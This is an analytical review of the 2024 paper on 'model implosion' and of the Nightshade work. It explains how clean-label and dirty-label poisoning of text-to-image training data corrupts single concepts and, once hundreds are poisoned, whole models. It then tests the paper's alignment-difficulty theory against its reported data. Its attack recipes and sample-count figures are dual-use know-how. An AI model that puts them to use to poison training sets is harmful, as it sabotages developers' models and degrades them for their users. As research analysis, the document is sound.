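# Why many small poisoning attacks can break an image generator: the 2024 paper "Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models"

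## What Nightshade found and left unexplained

Text-to-image generators are neural networks that turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers train them on hundreds of millions of captioned images gathered from the web, so anyone who publishes images online may be contributing to a future training set. In data poisoning, an attacker publishes images and captions designed to change what the trained model does, and waits for a scraper to collect them. Until 2023, the common view was that training sets were too large for such attacks to be practical against image generators. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) then reported in *Nightshade* that about a hundred doctored images could make a leading generator draw the wrong thing for one word. They also found that a few hundred such attacks on a single model ruined its pictures even for words nobody had attacked, but they did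 not explain why. A year later, Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) named this wider failure "model implosion" and proposed an explanation in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*.

### From prompt to picture

Most of the generators at issue are latent diffusion models, a design Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). The design starts with an autoencoder, usually a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and its decoder turns a latent back into pixels. Developers train the autoencoder once and reuse it.

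During training, a program adds random noise to the latent of a real image, and a denoising network (a U-Net) learns to predict that noise from the noisy latent and the image's caption. The loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the predicted noise. To generate an image, the program starts with a latent of pure noise, uses the network's predictions to remove the noise a little at a time, and passes the cleaned latent to the decoder.

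The caption reaches the denoising network through a text encoder, often the one from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder together with the denoising network, but in the models that Ding and colleagues study, both the VAE and the text encoder stay fixed while the generator is trained or fine-tuned. Poisoned data can therefore change only the denoising network, which combines text and image information in its cross-attention layers, and not how the system encodes a picture or a word.

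In cross-attention, the network computes a vector called a query from the image features at each location, and a key and a value from each word (strictly, each token) of the prompt. It stacks these vectors into matrices Q, K and V and computes the weights M = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where d is the number of entries in each query or key. The entry M_ij is the weight given to word j at location i. The layer outputs MV, which averages the word values at each location using these weights, and the network uses this output to update the image features. If training has corrupted the weights or values for "bird", every denoising step pulls the picture towards something other than a bird.

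Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, made these weights visible. Averaging the weights for one word over the denoising steps gives a grey-scale picture, the cross-attention map, whose bright areas are the parts of the image most strongly tied to that word. In a picture of a bear, the bear's pixels are bright in the map for "bear". Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing*, showed that the maps hold more than location. They trained classifiers on the maps alone and could tell with high accuracy which animal or colour the word named. A map with the wrong outline is therefore decent evidence that the model has tied the word to the wrong kind of thing.

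### Why one word is easy to poison

Suppose an attacker wants prompts for a bird to produce a chandelier. A concept is any common word in prompts that names an object or a style. Here, "bird" is the poisoned concept and "chandelier" is the target concept. In the crude method, called dirty-label poison, the attacker captions a photograph of a chandelier "bird". Anyone who looks at the pair can detect the mismatch, as can software that checks captions against images.

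Clean-label poison hides the mismatch between image and caption. The attacker starts with a real photograph of a bird and an accurate caption, generates a picture of a chandelier as an anchor, and alters the photograph slightly to bring its encoded features close to the anchor's. Nightshade does this by minimising the squared distance between the two sets of features, with a penalty if the visible change exceeds a small perceptual limit. Each image took an average of 94 seconds on a single graphics card. People still see a bird, but the generator trains on something close to a chandelier under the caption "bird". The attacker needs a copy of an open generator to compute the features, but doesn't need access to the victim's model. When the two models differed, attacks with 200 poisoned samples still succeeded at least 72% of the time.

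Shan and colleagues argued that the size of a poisoning attack should be compared with the clean data for the concept it targets, not with the whole training set. Earlier work on image classifiers had suggested that an attacker must control 5% to 20% of the training data, which would mean millions of images for a web-scale generator. But the clean data for any one concept is scarce, which Shan and colleagues call concept sparsity. In LAION-Aesthetic, an open training set of about 600 million pairs by their count, over 92% of concepts each appear with less than 0.04% of the images. "Anime" appears with 0.027% and "alien" with under 0.01%. Even when images linked to related words are counted, more than 92% of concepts each appear with less than 0.2%.

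Sparsity alone does not explain why a hundred poison images can be enough, because 0.04% of 600 million is still 240,000 images. Part of the explanation is that developers often update an existing model on new data instead of training from scratch. In an update of 100,000 pairs, the size that Shan and colleagues used, a concept with a 0.04% share has about 40 clean images. But even against a model trained from scratch, Nightshade succeeded on average with poison equal to 2% of the clean data related to the concept.

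The Nightshade paper attributes this to the consistency of its poison samples. Clean images of birds vary in species, pose, background and caption, so they push the model's weights in somewhat different directions, and the changes partly cancel out. Nightshade's samples all push the weights in the same direction, because the captions stay close to the poisoned word and the anchors are pictures that a generator produced for a plain request such as "a photo of chandelier".

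Shan and colleagues measured success as the share of generated images that a CLIP-based classifier assigned to some concept other than the poisoned one. For clean models, that share was below 8%. Against a model trained from scratch, the simple dirty-label attack reached 77% with 500 samples and 92% with 1,000. Against models already trained on far larger collections, it needed 750 samples to reach about 85%, while Nightshade needed roughly 100. One of those models was SDXL, whose denoising network is three times the size of its predecessors' (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023, *SDXL*).

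The damage spreads to related words, an effect that Shan and colleagues call bleed-through. A model poisoned on "dog" also fails on "puppy" and "husky". They measured this on SDXL across about 2,000 concepts, grouped by distance from the poisoned word in the text encoder's space. With 100 poisoned samples, the poisoned concept failed 85% of the time. Concepts within a distance of 3 failed 76% of the time, those between 3 and 6 failed 69%, and those between 6 and 9 failed 22%. The remaining 1,929 concepts, all further away, failed 5% of the time, which is no worse than a clean model. Tripling the number of poisoned samples raised the failure rate to 55% in the 6-to-9 band but only to 6% among the distant concepts, so even a heavy single attack damaged only nearby concepts.

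### Many attacks on one model

The Chicago team built Nightshade to help artists and other rights holders deter companies from training on their images without a licence. In a statement reported in *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024), the researchers said they aimed to raise the cost of unlicensed data until licensing becomes a viable alternative, not to break models. But when many people use the tool independently, they will poison many concepts at once.

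Two attacks can work on the same model without interfering with each other. After poisoning "dog" towards "cat" and "fantasy art" towards "impressionism", Shan and colleagues used both poisoned terms in one prompt and got a cat in an impressionist-like style. They then increased the number of attacks, choosing nouns at random and adding 100 poisoned samples for each, and scored the models in two ways.

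The alignment score uses CLIP to measure how well each generated image matches its prompt, averaged over 20,000 prompts. Higher scores are better. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), compares a group of generated images with a group of real ones. A recognition network converts every image into features, and FID is calculated from the mean m and covariance C of each group's features as ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½). A lower FID is better because it means the two groups have more similar features.

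| Poisoned concepts | SDXL, alignment | SDXL, FID | Trained from scratch, alignment | Trained from scratch, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 15.0 | 0.31 | 17.2 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 28.5 | 0.29 | 22.5 |
| 250 | 0.24 | 39.6 | 0.27 | 29.3 |
| 500 | 0.21 | 47.4 | 0.24 | 36.1 |
| 1,000 | – | – | 0.22 | 44.2 |
| Pure noise, for comparison | 0.20 | 49.4 | 0.20 | 49.4 |

A model that outputs random noise gets an alignment score of 0.20. Poisoning 500 concepts lowered SDXL's score from 0.33 to 0.21, which erased over 90% of its lead over noise. With 250 poisoned concepts, SDXL did worse on both measures than AttnGAN, a generator from 2017 that scored 0.26 and 35.5.

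The averages combine prompts that contain a poisoned word with prompts that do not, so the direct evidence on unpoisoned concepts is a set of sample pictures for "a person", "a painting" and "seashell". These degrade visibly at 250 poisoned concepts and look like noise at 500 to 1,000. The phrase "a small number of samples" is accurate only per concept, since 500 attacks of 100 samples each add 50,000 poisoned pairs. With 100,000 clean pairs in the update set, that is a third of the data, though the paper's appendix gives 50,000 clean pairs, which would make it half. A large share of poison cannot fully explain the damage, because the model trained from scratch had a million clean pairs. The same 50,000 poisoned pairs were under 5% of its data, and its alignment score still fell to 0.24.

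Shan and colleagues suggested two possible causes. Before the test, they reasoned that a generator forms coarse features first, such as those of a medium-sized animal, and later refines them into a dog. Attacks on many specific concepts might therefore damage the coarse features those concepts share. After the test, they pointed to the mismatch between text and images in the poisoned pairs, which they said "increases the difficulty of learning text-image alignment in the model" and corrupts cross-attention. They left "further analysis of its cause to future work".

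### The 2024 paper and what it means by implosion

Wenxin Ding, Shawn Shan, Ben Zhao and Haitao Zheng, who had all worked on the Nightshade paper, carried out the future work with a new co-author, Cathy Li. They presented it in October 2024 at CCS, a computer security conference of the Association for Computing Machinery. They ask whether implosion occurs consistently across tasks, datasets and model architectures, what mechanism causes it, which models are most susceptible, and whether existing defences help. Their explanation develops the second of the earlier guesses, using a score for how hard a training set's pairings of text and image are to learn. Because four of them had helped discover the effect, their paper is not an independent check that it exists. Other papers have since used the term, including *Awakening the Hydra* (2026), which is about attacks that plant hidden triggers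 in image generators.

Ding and colleagues use cross-attention maps to describe a model's states. They fine-tuned one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a predecessor of SDXL, on clean data only. They fine-tuned a second on a set of 20,000 pairs, including 200 poisoned samples that linked "fish" to bicycles, and a third on a similar set that linked "bird" to chandeliers. Given the prompt "a photo of bird", the first two copies produced maps with the outline of a bird, and the third produced a map with the outline of a chandelier. Single-concept poisoning thus leaves the model with a definite association for every word, including a wrong one for the poisoned word.

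In an imploded model, the map usually shows no recognisable object, whether or not anyone poisoned the word. Ding and colleagues raised the number of poisoned concepts from 100 to 500, with only 40 samples each. As they did, the maps for "seashell" and "balloon", both unpoisoned, turned into scattered noise and the pictures became incoherent.

Implosion is easily confused with model collapse, which has a different cause. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, define collapse as a process over generations of models. Each model trains on the output of the one before, rare cases drop out first, and the last models bear little resemblance to the original data. They call data poisoning a fundamentally different setting. The term "model collapse" is now used more loosely, and Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*,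 counted eight definitions in the research literature, but all eight concern models trained on model output. Implosion, by contrast, follows a single round of training on mismatched pairs.

Implosion is harder to distinguish from bleed-through. Ding and colleagues count two words as unrelated when their text embeddings lie more than 4.8 apart, yet in Nightshade's measurements a single attack still did damage at distances of 6 to 9. About 70 of the 2,000 concepts in that test lay within a distance of 9 of the poisoned one. If attackers poison 250 concepts at random from such a vocabulary, an average untouched concept has eight or nine poisoned neighbours within that distance, and with 500 it has about seventeen. Some of the harm to "unrelated" words may therefore come from many weak bleed-through effects combined. But the results look different. Bleed-through from one attack can make a prompt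 for a husky produce a cat, whereas implosion produces images with no recognizable subject. An explanation has to show how a combination of attacks, each pushing the model towards a definite picture, can produce noise.

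## Alignment difficulty: the definition, the theorem and the conjectures

Ding and colleagues analyse a simplified problem, rather than the image generator itself, to explain how poisoning attacks that each target a specific wrong picture could together produce noise. They treat training cross-attention as matching two graphs, define a score for how difficult a training set makes that matching, and work out how the score changes as attackers poison more concepts. They prove one theorem about the score, but how a high score affects a generator remains a conjecture.

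### Words and pictures as two graphs

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, joined by edges. Each vertex of the text graph is a text embedding, the list of numbers that the text encoder produces for a caption, and each edge has a weight that reflects how similar its two captions are. The image graph is built the same way from image embeddings. The trained generator maps the text graph to the image graph by matching each caption to the image embedding it will use for the picture. The training pairs are known matches, from which the generator has to learn the rest. Ding and colleagues call this task supervised graph alignment, where "supervised" refers to the known matches.

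The learner also has two kinds of prior knowledge. The first is a rough measure of the distance between any image and any caption. If that measure were perfect, the learner could choose the closest image for every caption without any training. Relying on this measure is called feature-based alignment. The second kind comes from the layout of each graph, because if two captions lie close together, their images probably should too. Relying on the layout is called structure-based alignment.

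The idea of aligning images and text by matching graphs comes from *Graph Optimal Transport for Cross-Domain Alignment* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2020). Each graph there represents a single image or sentence, and its vertices are the objects in the image or the words in the sentence. Chen, Gan and colleagues explain that a method that compared only the similarities within each graph could match the wrong pairs, because "boy" and "girl" are about as similar as "football" and "basketball". Ding and colleagues apply the idea on a larger scale, where each graph represents a whole collection and each vertex is a whole image or caption.

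The graph problem leaves out most of what happens inside a diffusion model, including cross-attention layers, denoising steps and picture regions. It also has no training procedure, so it can't show whether a lower learning rate or a different order of the data would prevent the damage. Ding and colleagues hypothesize that cross-attention corresponds to graph alignment. They test this only indirectly, by checking whether their score tracks the quality of real models' pictures.

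### The formula and where it comes from

For a training set T of N pairs, alignment difficulty (AD) is

AD(T) = (α/N) · Σᵢ D_img:txt(xᵢ, yᵢ) + ((1 − α)/N²) · Σᵢ Σₖ |D_img(xᵢ, xₖ) − D_txt(yᵢ, yₖ)|

Here xᵢ is the image embedding and yᵢ the text embedding of pair i. D_img:txt is the distance between an image and a caption, D_img the distance between two images, and D_txt the distance between two captions. All three range from 0 to 1, as does α, which sets the balance between the two terms. Without their weights, the left-hand term is feature AD, the average distance between an image and its own caption, and the right-hand term is structure AD, the average gap between image distance and caption distance over every two training pairs.

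A photograph of a chandelier with the caption "bird" can raise both feature AD and structure AD. It adds to feature AD because the image is far from its caption. It adds to structure AD because its caption is close to that of an ordinary bird pair while its image is far from that pair's image, and the reverse is true for an ordinary chandelier pair.

The formula adapts the Fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which Vayer, Chapel and colleagues introduced in *Optimal Transport for structured data with application on graphs* (2018). Optimal transport is the study of how to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. The Fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance has the same two components as AD, but the matches aren't known in advance, so it is the smallest value over all possible ways of matching the vertices of two graphs, including partial matches. Ding and colleagues skip this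 search and compute the value for the matching in the training set, which pairs every image with its own caption.

Dropping the search makes the score sensitive to poison. If someone shuffled the captions in a clean dataset, the Fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance would stay the same, because the search could still find the original matching among the same images and captions. But AD would rise, because the wrong pairings would be part of the data it scores.

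Ding and colleagues set α to 0.8, citing Chen and colleagues, whose evidence is a test on English-to-Vietnamese translation. In that test, a weight of 0.8 on features gave a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) of 29.92, against 29.65 for a weight of 0.5 and 29.49 for features alone. The test has no bearing on image generation, but the choice of α does not change the direction of the results, since AD still rises with the number of poisoned concepts when α is 0.5.

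The choice of distances matters more. Ding and colleagues compute all three from CLIP embeddings, so AD depends on the training data, not the generator. But clean-label poison targets the generator's own encoder, and Shan and colleagues found that its alterations have little effect on the features that alignment models such as CLIP extract. AD may therefore understate how much clean-label poison changes what the generator learns.

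Fine-tuning needs a further step. The base models in the experiments had each already learned from more than 170 million pairs. If Ding and colleagues computed AD on the old and new data together, 50,000 new pairs would be about 0.03% of the total and would hardly affect the score, although they can change the model a great deal. They therefore estimate AD as a weighted sum:

(1 − λ) · AD(T₀) + λ · AD(T)

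T₀ is the original training data, T is the new data, and λ, between 0 and 1, represents the new data's influence on the model's weights. For a given base model and a fixed λ, the sum rises and falls with AD(T), so the researchers can track AD(T) instead, without knowing λ.

### One poisoned concept

Suppose attackers poison only "bird". They replace m of its n_p training pairs with samples whose images the model encodes as chandeliers, so the poison share is ρ = m/N. Ding and colleagues estimate that AD rises by at most

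α · ρ · Δ_feature + 2(1 − α) · ρ · ((n_p + n_t)/N − ρ) · Δ_structure

where n_t is the number of training pairs for chandeliers. The two Δs, which are at most 1, are the largest increases that one poisoned sample can cause in the distance between image and caption and in the disagreement with another pair.

The feature part follows from the formula for AD, since m of the N samples each add at most Δ_feature to an average weighted by α. For the structure part, Ding and colleagues assume that a poisoned sample creates new disagreements only with the n_p − m remaining bird pairs and the n_t chandelier pairs. Each disagreement counts twice because the sum covers both orders. Birds and chandeliers make up a tiny part of the dataset, so the structure part is nearly zero and the limit is close to α times the poison share. For a share of 1% and an α of 0.8, that is 0.008. In a fine-tuning test with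 that share, AD was 0.444, compared with 0.441 for clean data.

This result leads to Conjecture 4.1, which holds that since poisoning one concept hardly changes AD, the model should learn the poisoned data as effectively as clean data. It would learn the false pairing for "bird" and keep the true pairings for everything else, as the cross-attention maps for birds and chandeliers suggested.

The conjecture explains why a false pairing is no harder to learn than a true one, but not why about 100 false samples outweigh the clean ones. The training set still contains images of real birds captioned "bird", and a model that learned this data faithfully would draw birds and chandeliers in proportion to their numbers.

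For small update sets, concept sparsity completes the argument, because the poisoned samples outnumber the clean ones and a faithful learner would mostly draw the target concept. Sparsity alone does not explain the attack's success on models trained from scratch. Nightshade succeeded there with poison at 2% of the related clean data, even though a faithful learner would draw a chandelier for only about one bird prompt in fifty. That success also depends on the poison being consistent, which feature AD does not measure. Forty bird captions paired with images of chandeliers get about the same feature score as forty bird captions paired with images of forty unrelated objects.

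### Many poisoned concepts

For attacks on many concepts, Ding and colleagues prove a theorem about an idealised dataset. The dataset has C concepts, each with n = N/C pairs, and every distance is 0 or 1. Two images, or two captions, are at distance 0 if they show or describe the same concept and at distance 1 otherwise. The distance between an image and its own caption is 0 in a clean pair and 1 in a poisoned pair. Attackers poison C_P of the concepts by replacing m of the n pairs in each, where m is fixed and less than n. No two poisoned concepts share a target.

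Theorem 4.2 states that, when concepts are well separated in this way, there is a configuration of the poisoned data for which AD increases with C_P. Ding and colleagues prove it by counting mismatches:

- Clean data has an AD of 0, because every image matches its caption and every image distance equals the corresponding caption distance.
- Each of the m · C_P poisoned samples adds 1 to the feature sum. The feature term is therefore αmC_P/N.
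- Within a poisoned concept, all captions agree, but the m poisoned images differ from the n − m clean ones. Counted in both orders, that makes 2m(n − m) disagreements.
- The m poisoned images also match the clean images of the target concept, while the captions differ. The target has n − m clean images if attackers have poisoned it too, and n if they have not, so this adds at least another 2m(n − m).

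Adding these up over all poisoned concepts gives

AD ≥ αmC_P/N + 4(1 − α)m(n − m)C_P/N²

Both terms on the right grow in proportion to C_P. The two sides are equal when every target is also a poisoned concept, so AD must grow with C_P in that configuration. This proves the theorem, which is only a claim that some such configuration exists.

The two terms differ enormously in size. Take a dataset of 50,000 pairs, made up of 1,000 concepts with 50 pairs each, and set α to 0.8. If every target is also a poisoned concept, the formula gives these values:

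| Poisoned concepts | Poisoned samples in each | Poison share | Feature term | Structure term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 8% | 0.064 | 0.00001 |
| 250 | 40 | 20% | 0.16 | 0.00003 |
| 500 | 40 | 40% | 0.32 | 0.00006 |
| 500 | 20 | 20% | 0.16 | 0.00010 |

In the theorem's setting, AD is almost exactly α times the poison share. It grows with the number of poisoned concepts because each new concept adds 40 poisoned samples. When the total number of poisoned samples stays the same, the number of concepts makes almost no difference. Forty samples in each of 250 concepts and twenty in each of 500 both total 10,000, and their AD values differ by less than 0.0001. Ding and colleagues title the theorem "Benefits of Poisoning More Concepts", but nearly all the benefit it establishes comes from adding more poison. It gives no reason to think that many weak attacks do more harm than a few strong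 ones with the same total.

### From a high score to a broken model

The theorem describes AD but not what a generator will draw. To connect the two, Ding and colleagues hypothesize that AD reflects how much learning capacity a model needs to capture the pairings in its training data. Conjecture 4.3 is that, with enough poisoned concepts, AD exceeds the model's capacity. The model then cannot learn the true pattern and instead learns a weighted average of the image embeddings associated with each caption. That average can be an "undefined" embedding, which contains little information and depicts nothing.

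"Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models" attributes this to what it calls entanglement. Suppose one attacker poisons "bird" with chandeliers and another poisons "chandelier" with bicycles. Bird captions are now paired with images of birds and chandeliers, and chandelier captions with images of chandeliers and bicycles. Hundreds of attacks create many such links, which can affect words that nobody poisoned, either because images of those words serve as targets or because the words lie close to poisoned ones. This may explain how specific errors produce noise, since a point between the embeddings of a bird, a chandelier and a bicycle need not correspond to a picture of anything.

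But AD hardly measures entanglement. In the proof, the conflict between clean and poisoned images of the same concept appears only in the structure term, which makes up about 0.02% of the total in the example with 500 concepts and 40 samples in each. The feature term makes up the rest and measures how far the pairs depart from prior knowledge. Such a departure need not be hard to learn. Suppose attackers replaced every image of every concept, so that all bird captions came with pictures of chandeliers, all chandelier captions with pictures of bicycles, and so on. The theorem excludes this case because it requires m to be smaller than n, but the formula still gives an AD of 0.8, far above any value in the table. Yet each word would still have exactly one kind of picture, so in the idealised setting a network trained from scratch would face its original task with the names exchanged.

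A high AD more plausibly indicates difficulty for a fine-tuned model, because training has to overwrite pairings the model has already learned. Even there, contradictory examples for the same word may matter more than distance from prior knowledge. *Awakening the Hydra* takes the same alignment view but emphasizes contradiction, attributing implosion to incompatible pictures paired with the same word and to overlapping attention patterns.

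A proved result partly supports the claim about averaging. *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models* (2024) studies diffusion models whose training labels are sometimes wrong, where the chance of an error depends only on the true class. Its theorem is about the score, which is the direction in which to change a noisy image to make it more probable for a given label. A diffusion model in effect estimates this direction when it predicts the noise in an image. The theorem shows that the score for an unreliable label is a weighted average of the scores for the true labels, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, so mislabelled data does lead a diffusion model to learn averages.

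However, a model that learns these averages exactly should not produce noise. Given the prompt "bird", it would sometimes generate a bird and sometimes a chandelier, but not a meaningless blend of the two, because the weights depend on the image at each step. While the image is mostly noise, the weights may be spread over several classes, but once a chandelier begins to emerge, nearly all the weight shifts to "chandelier" and the remaining steps complete it. Conjecture 4.3 therefore holds only if the model learns the averages badly, for instance by blending classes in the same proportions at every step. Whether it does so depends on its capacity and training, which the graph abstraction does not represent.

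Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot give the value of AD at which a model implodes, because that depends on the model's architecture and embedding spaces. Without this threshold or a separate measure of capacity, the conjecture is hard to refute, because a model that survives a high AD may simply have more capacity. The conjecture does imply that, other things being equal, a model with more capacity should withstand more poison.

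The paper also warns against comparing AD values across datasets, because they depend on the embedding spaces and the distribution of distances. Clean data has an AD of 0 in the theorem and 0.441 in the paper's main experiments, so the 0.32 in the example does not mean that its poisoned data is easier to learn than the clean data in those experiments. Only changes in AD within one dataset, using the same distance measure, are informative.

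The weighted sum for fine-tuning applies only when the base model is clean. Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 all continued the training of earlier versions, according to Shan and colleagues. A web scraper could collect poisoned images for every round, so the base model may already be poisoned. Ding and colleagues leave calculating AD for such a model to future work.

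## What the experiments show, and how far they support the explanation

Ding and colleagues tested their explanation by building training sets with increasing shares of poisoned data, calculating the AD of each, and scoring the pictures produced by models trained on them. The pictures generally got worse as AD rose, as the explanation predicts. But AD rose because the share of poisoned data rose, and most of the tests can't show which of the two made the pictures worse.

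### The main test

For the main test, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on sets of 50,000 image-caption pairs from LAION-Aesthetics. They chose up to 500 concepts from a pool of 500 common nouns, gave each a random target, and included 40 poisoned samples per concept. They made dirty-label poison by generating images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the prompt "a photo of" the target, then pairing each image with a real caption about the poisoned concept. They made clean-label poison with the published Nightshade code.

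Each model then generated five images for each of the 500 nouns in the pool and 500 others that were never poisoned. An image passes the prompt-match test if its CLIP similarity to the prompt exceeds 0.236, a threshold that 90% of a clean model's images pass. It passes the aesthetic test if an automatic score, also based on CLIP, exceeds 6.5. Model utility is the fraction of images that pass both tests.

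| Poison | Poisoned concepts | Poison share | AD | Prompt match, unpoisoned concepts | Prompt match, poisoned concepts | Aesthetic test | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0.441 | 0.900 | – | 0.906 | 0.884 |
| Dirty-label | 100 | 8% | 0.470 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.849 | 0.576 |
| Dirty-label | 250 | 20% | 0.515 | 0.435 | 0.427 | 0.817 | 0.416 |
| Dirty-label | 500 | 40% | 0.592 | 0.340 | 0.374 | 0.766 | 0.356 |
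| Clean-label | 100 | 8% | 0.446 | 0.717 | 0.810 | 0.849 | 0.663 |
| Clean-label | 250 | 20% | 0.453 | 0.625 | 0.604 | 0.782 | 0.552 |
| Clean-label | 500 | 40% | 0.465 | 0.548 | 0.584 | 0.721 | 0.473 |

With either kind of poison, the first 100 poisoned concepts caused more than half of the total damage. The paper gives only one number per setting, so readers can't tell how much the results would vary between training runs.

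In a separate test of single attacks, Ding and colleagues trained five models, each with one poisoned concept that made up 1% of the data, or 500 samples if the training set was the usual size. Only 11.6% of pictures for the poisoned concept matched the prompt, compared with 83.2% for unpoisoned concepts. However, 92% of the pictures for the poisoned concept passed the aesthetic test, and AD hardly changed. This fits Conjecture 4.1, since the models seem to have learned the false pairing and produced good pictures of the wrong thing.

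### Poisoned words fare no worse than others

In the main test, by contrast, poisoned concepts failed about as often as unpoisoned ones. With 100 clean-label concepts, images matched the prompt 81% of the time for poisoned concepts and 72% for unpoisoned ones. Most of these attacks therefore did not replace the poisoned concept with its target, since that would have lowered the match rate towards the 11.6% seen in the single-concept test. Forty samples are too few to replace a concept, but together the attacks harmed every kind of prompt.

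This makes it less likely that implosion is just many bleed-through effects added together, because bleed-through is strongest at the poisoned word. Poisoned synonyms can't explain the damage either. About 22% of the nouns in the second pool have a synonym in the first. Even if all of those had failed every time and the rest had kept the clean rate of 0.90, the average for unpoisoned concepts would have been about 0.71. The actual average with 500 dirty-label concepts was 0.34.

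The same result is hard to reconcile with Conjecture 4.3, according to which the damage comes from averaging over conflicting images. If that were so, a poisoned word should be damaged more than an unpoisoned one, because it has conflicting images of its own as well as links to other poisoned words.

The cross-attention maps give more direct evidence about the mechanism. The scattered noise that Ding and colleagues found in the map for "seashell" also appeared in the maps for "apple", which they had poisoned towards "hat", and for the unpoisoned "turtle". They saw this both in a fine-tuned model and in one trained from scratch. For prompts with two objects, such as "a photo of book under the clock", the maps for the two words were shapeless and very similar, which suggests that the model no longer distinguished between the words.

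The maps show that cross-attention has stopped working properly, but not that it failed first. Each map depends on the picture's features as well as the words, so a picture without shapes would produce a shapeless map whatever had gone wrong.

It is also unclear how often an imploded model produces noise. With 500 concepts poisoned by dirty-label attacks, 77% of pictures still passed the aesthetic test, including nearly two-thirds of those that failed to match the prompt. Either the model often drew attractive pictures of the wrong thing, or the aesthetic test passes incoherent pictures. *Awakening the Hydra* reports a similar pattern when eight attackers in turn used Nightshade on Stable Diffusion 1.5. At 500 concepts, accuracy on clean prompts had fallen from 96% to 57%, but FID had risen only from 18.7 to 21.6. In the original Nightshade test on SDXL, however, FID came close to that of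 pure noise.

### Other models

Ding and colleagues repeated the dirty-label test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, and models trained from scratch with 150,000 pairs. AD depends only on the data, so it is the same for every model to within 0.001. The table shows model utility.

| Poisoned concepts | AD | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SDXL | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
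| 0 | 0.441 | 0.884 | 0.891 | 0.877 | 0.728 |
| 100 | 0.470 | 0.576 | 0.181 | 0.495 | 0.522 |
| 250 | 0.515 | 0.416 | 0.170 | 0.456 | 0.468 |
| 500 | 0.592 | 0.356 | 0.116 | 0.384 | 0.478 |

The paper concludes that poison is more effective against Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL than against version 1.5. This is clearly true of version 2.1, but SDXL did worse than version 1.5 only at 100 poisoned concepts, and did slightly better at 250 and 500. SDXL has a much larger denoising network, but because its results are mixed, the comparison is a weak test of the idea that models with more capacity withstand more poison.

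Many of the pictures from the poisoned Stable Diffusion 2.1 were a single block of colour. Ding and colleagues suspect that the cause is the decoder, which was fine-tuned on high-quality images and may be unable to turn an unusual latent into a picture. If so, part of the lost utility has little to do with how hard the data is to align. Versions 1.5 and 2.1 share an encoder, so researchers could test this by passing the damaged model's latents through the version 1.5 decoder and seeing whether the blocks of colour remain.

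For the models trained from scratch, the text gives 40 poisoned samples per concept, but the reported scores fit 120. The paper's rule is 0.08% of the training set, which is 120 out of 150,000. With 40, the poison share at 500 concepts would have been 13%, and feature AD would have been about 0.58 instead of the reported 0.703. These models also stopped getting worse between 250 and 500 concepts. Utility went from 0.468 to 0.478, even though AD rose from 0.516 to 0.592.

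### Alignment difficulty or poison share?

Ding and colleagues call 40 samples per concept a "very weak poisoning scenario", but 500 such attacks put 20,000 poisoned samples into a set of 50,000. The paper also says that Shan and colleagues assumed 40 samples per concept for Nightshade, whereas they report using 100 in their tests of many attacks. The overall share is still similar to that in the Nightshade test on SDXL, where poisoned samples from 500 attacks made up between a third and a half of the data.

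The overall share of poisoned pairs matters because it almost completely determines AD in the dirty-label tests. In the paper's tables, feature AD is 0.514 for clean data and 0.551, 0.608 and 0.703 at poison shares of 8%, 20% and 40%. Dividing each increase over the clean value by the poison share, a calculation the paper does not make, gives 0.46, 0.47 and 0.47. Feature AD rises almost in proportion to the poison share because the average distance between image and caption is about 0.98 for dirty-label pairs, 0.47 higher than the 0.51 for clean pairs. Any damage that correlates with AD in these tests therefore correlates equally well with the poison share.

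A test on rarer words has the same problem. Ding and colleagues poisoned the 500 nouns ranked between 1,501 and 2,000 by frequency, and separately the top 500. AD was 0.599 for the rarer words and 0.592 for the common ones. Utility on a third group of nouns, which were not poisoned, was 0.392 after poisoning the rarer words and 0.375 after poisoning the common ones. The researchers take this as further evidence that AD and performance are strongly linked. But the poison share was 40% in both cases, so the results would also be similar if only the share mattered.

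Structure AD might have set the two apart, since it compares pairs with one another and should register conflicts between concepts. It fell slightly instead. At 500 concepts it had gone from 0.1493 to 0.1440 with dirty-label poison and to 0.1369 with clean-label poison. Ding and colleagues suggest two reasons for the dirty-label fall:

- They chose poisoned concepts and targets at random, so the changes to the structure point in many directions and can cancel out.
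- Clean data already has a complicated structure, and the poisoned pairs bring relatively strong associations between text and image, which slightly lowers the score.

Both reasons are plausible, but the explanation still lacks a measurement of entanglement. According to Conjecture 4.3, entangled concepts make the data too hard to learn, but the part of AD best suited to detecting entanglement fell as the models broke.

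### Two kinds of poison, one yardstick

Clean-label poison raises AD much less than dirty-label poison at the same share, so comparing the two partly separates the effect of AD from that of the amount of poison. The comparison does not support AD as the explanation. With 500 clean-label concepts, AD was 0.465 and utility was 0.473. With 100 dirty-label concepts, AD was slightly higher, at 0.470, but utility was also higher, at 0.576, whereas the explanation predicts lower utility when AD is higher.

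Across the seven Stable Diffusion 1.5 models in the main table, the linear correlation with utility is −0.75 for AD and −0.83 for poison share. Seven models are too few to show that poison share is the better predictor, but AD does no better than this simple measure of how much poison was used. The type of poison also matters, since dirty-label poison did more damage than clean-label poison at every share.

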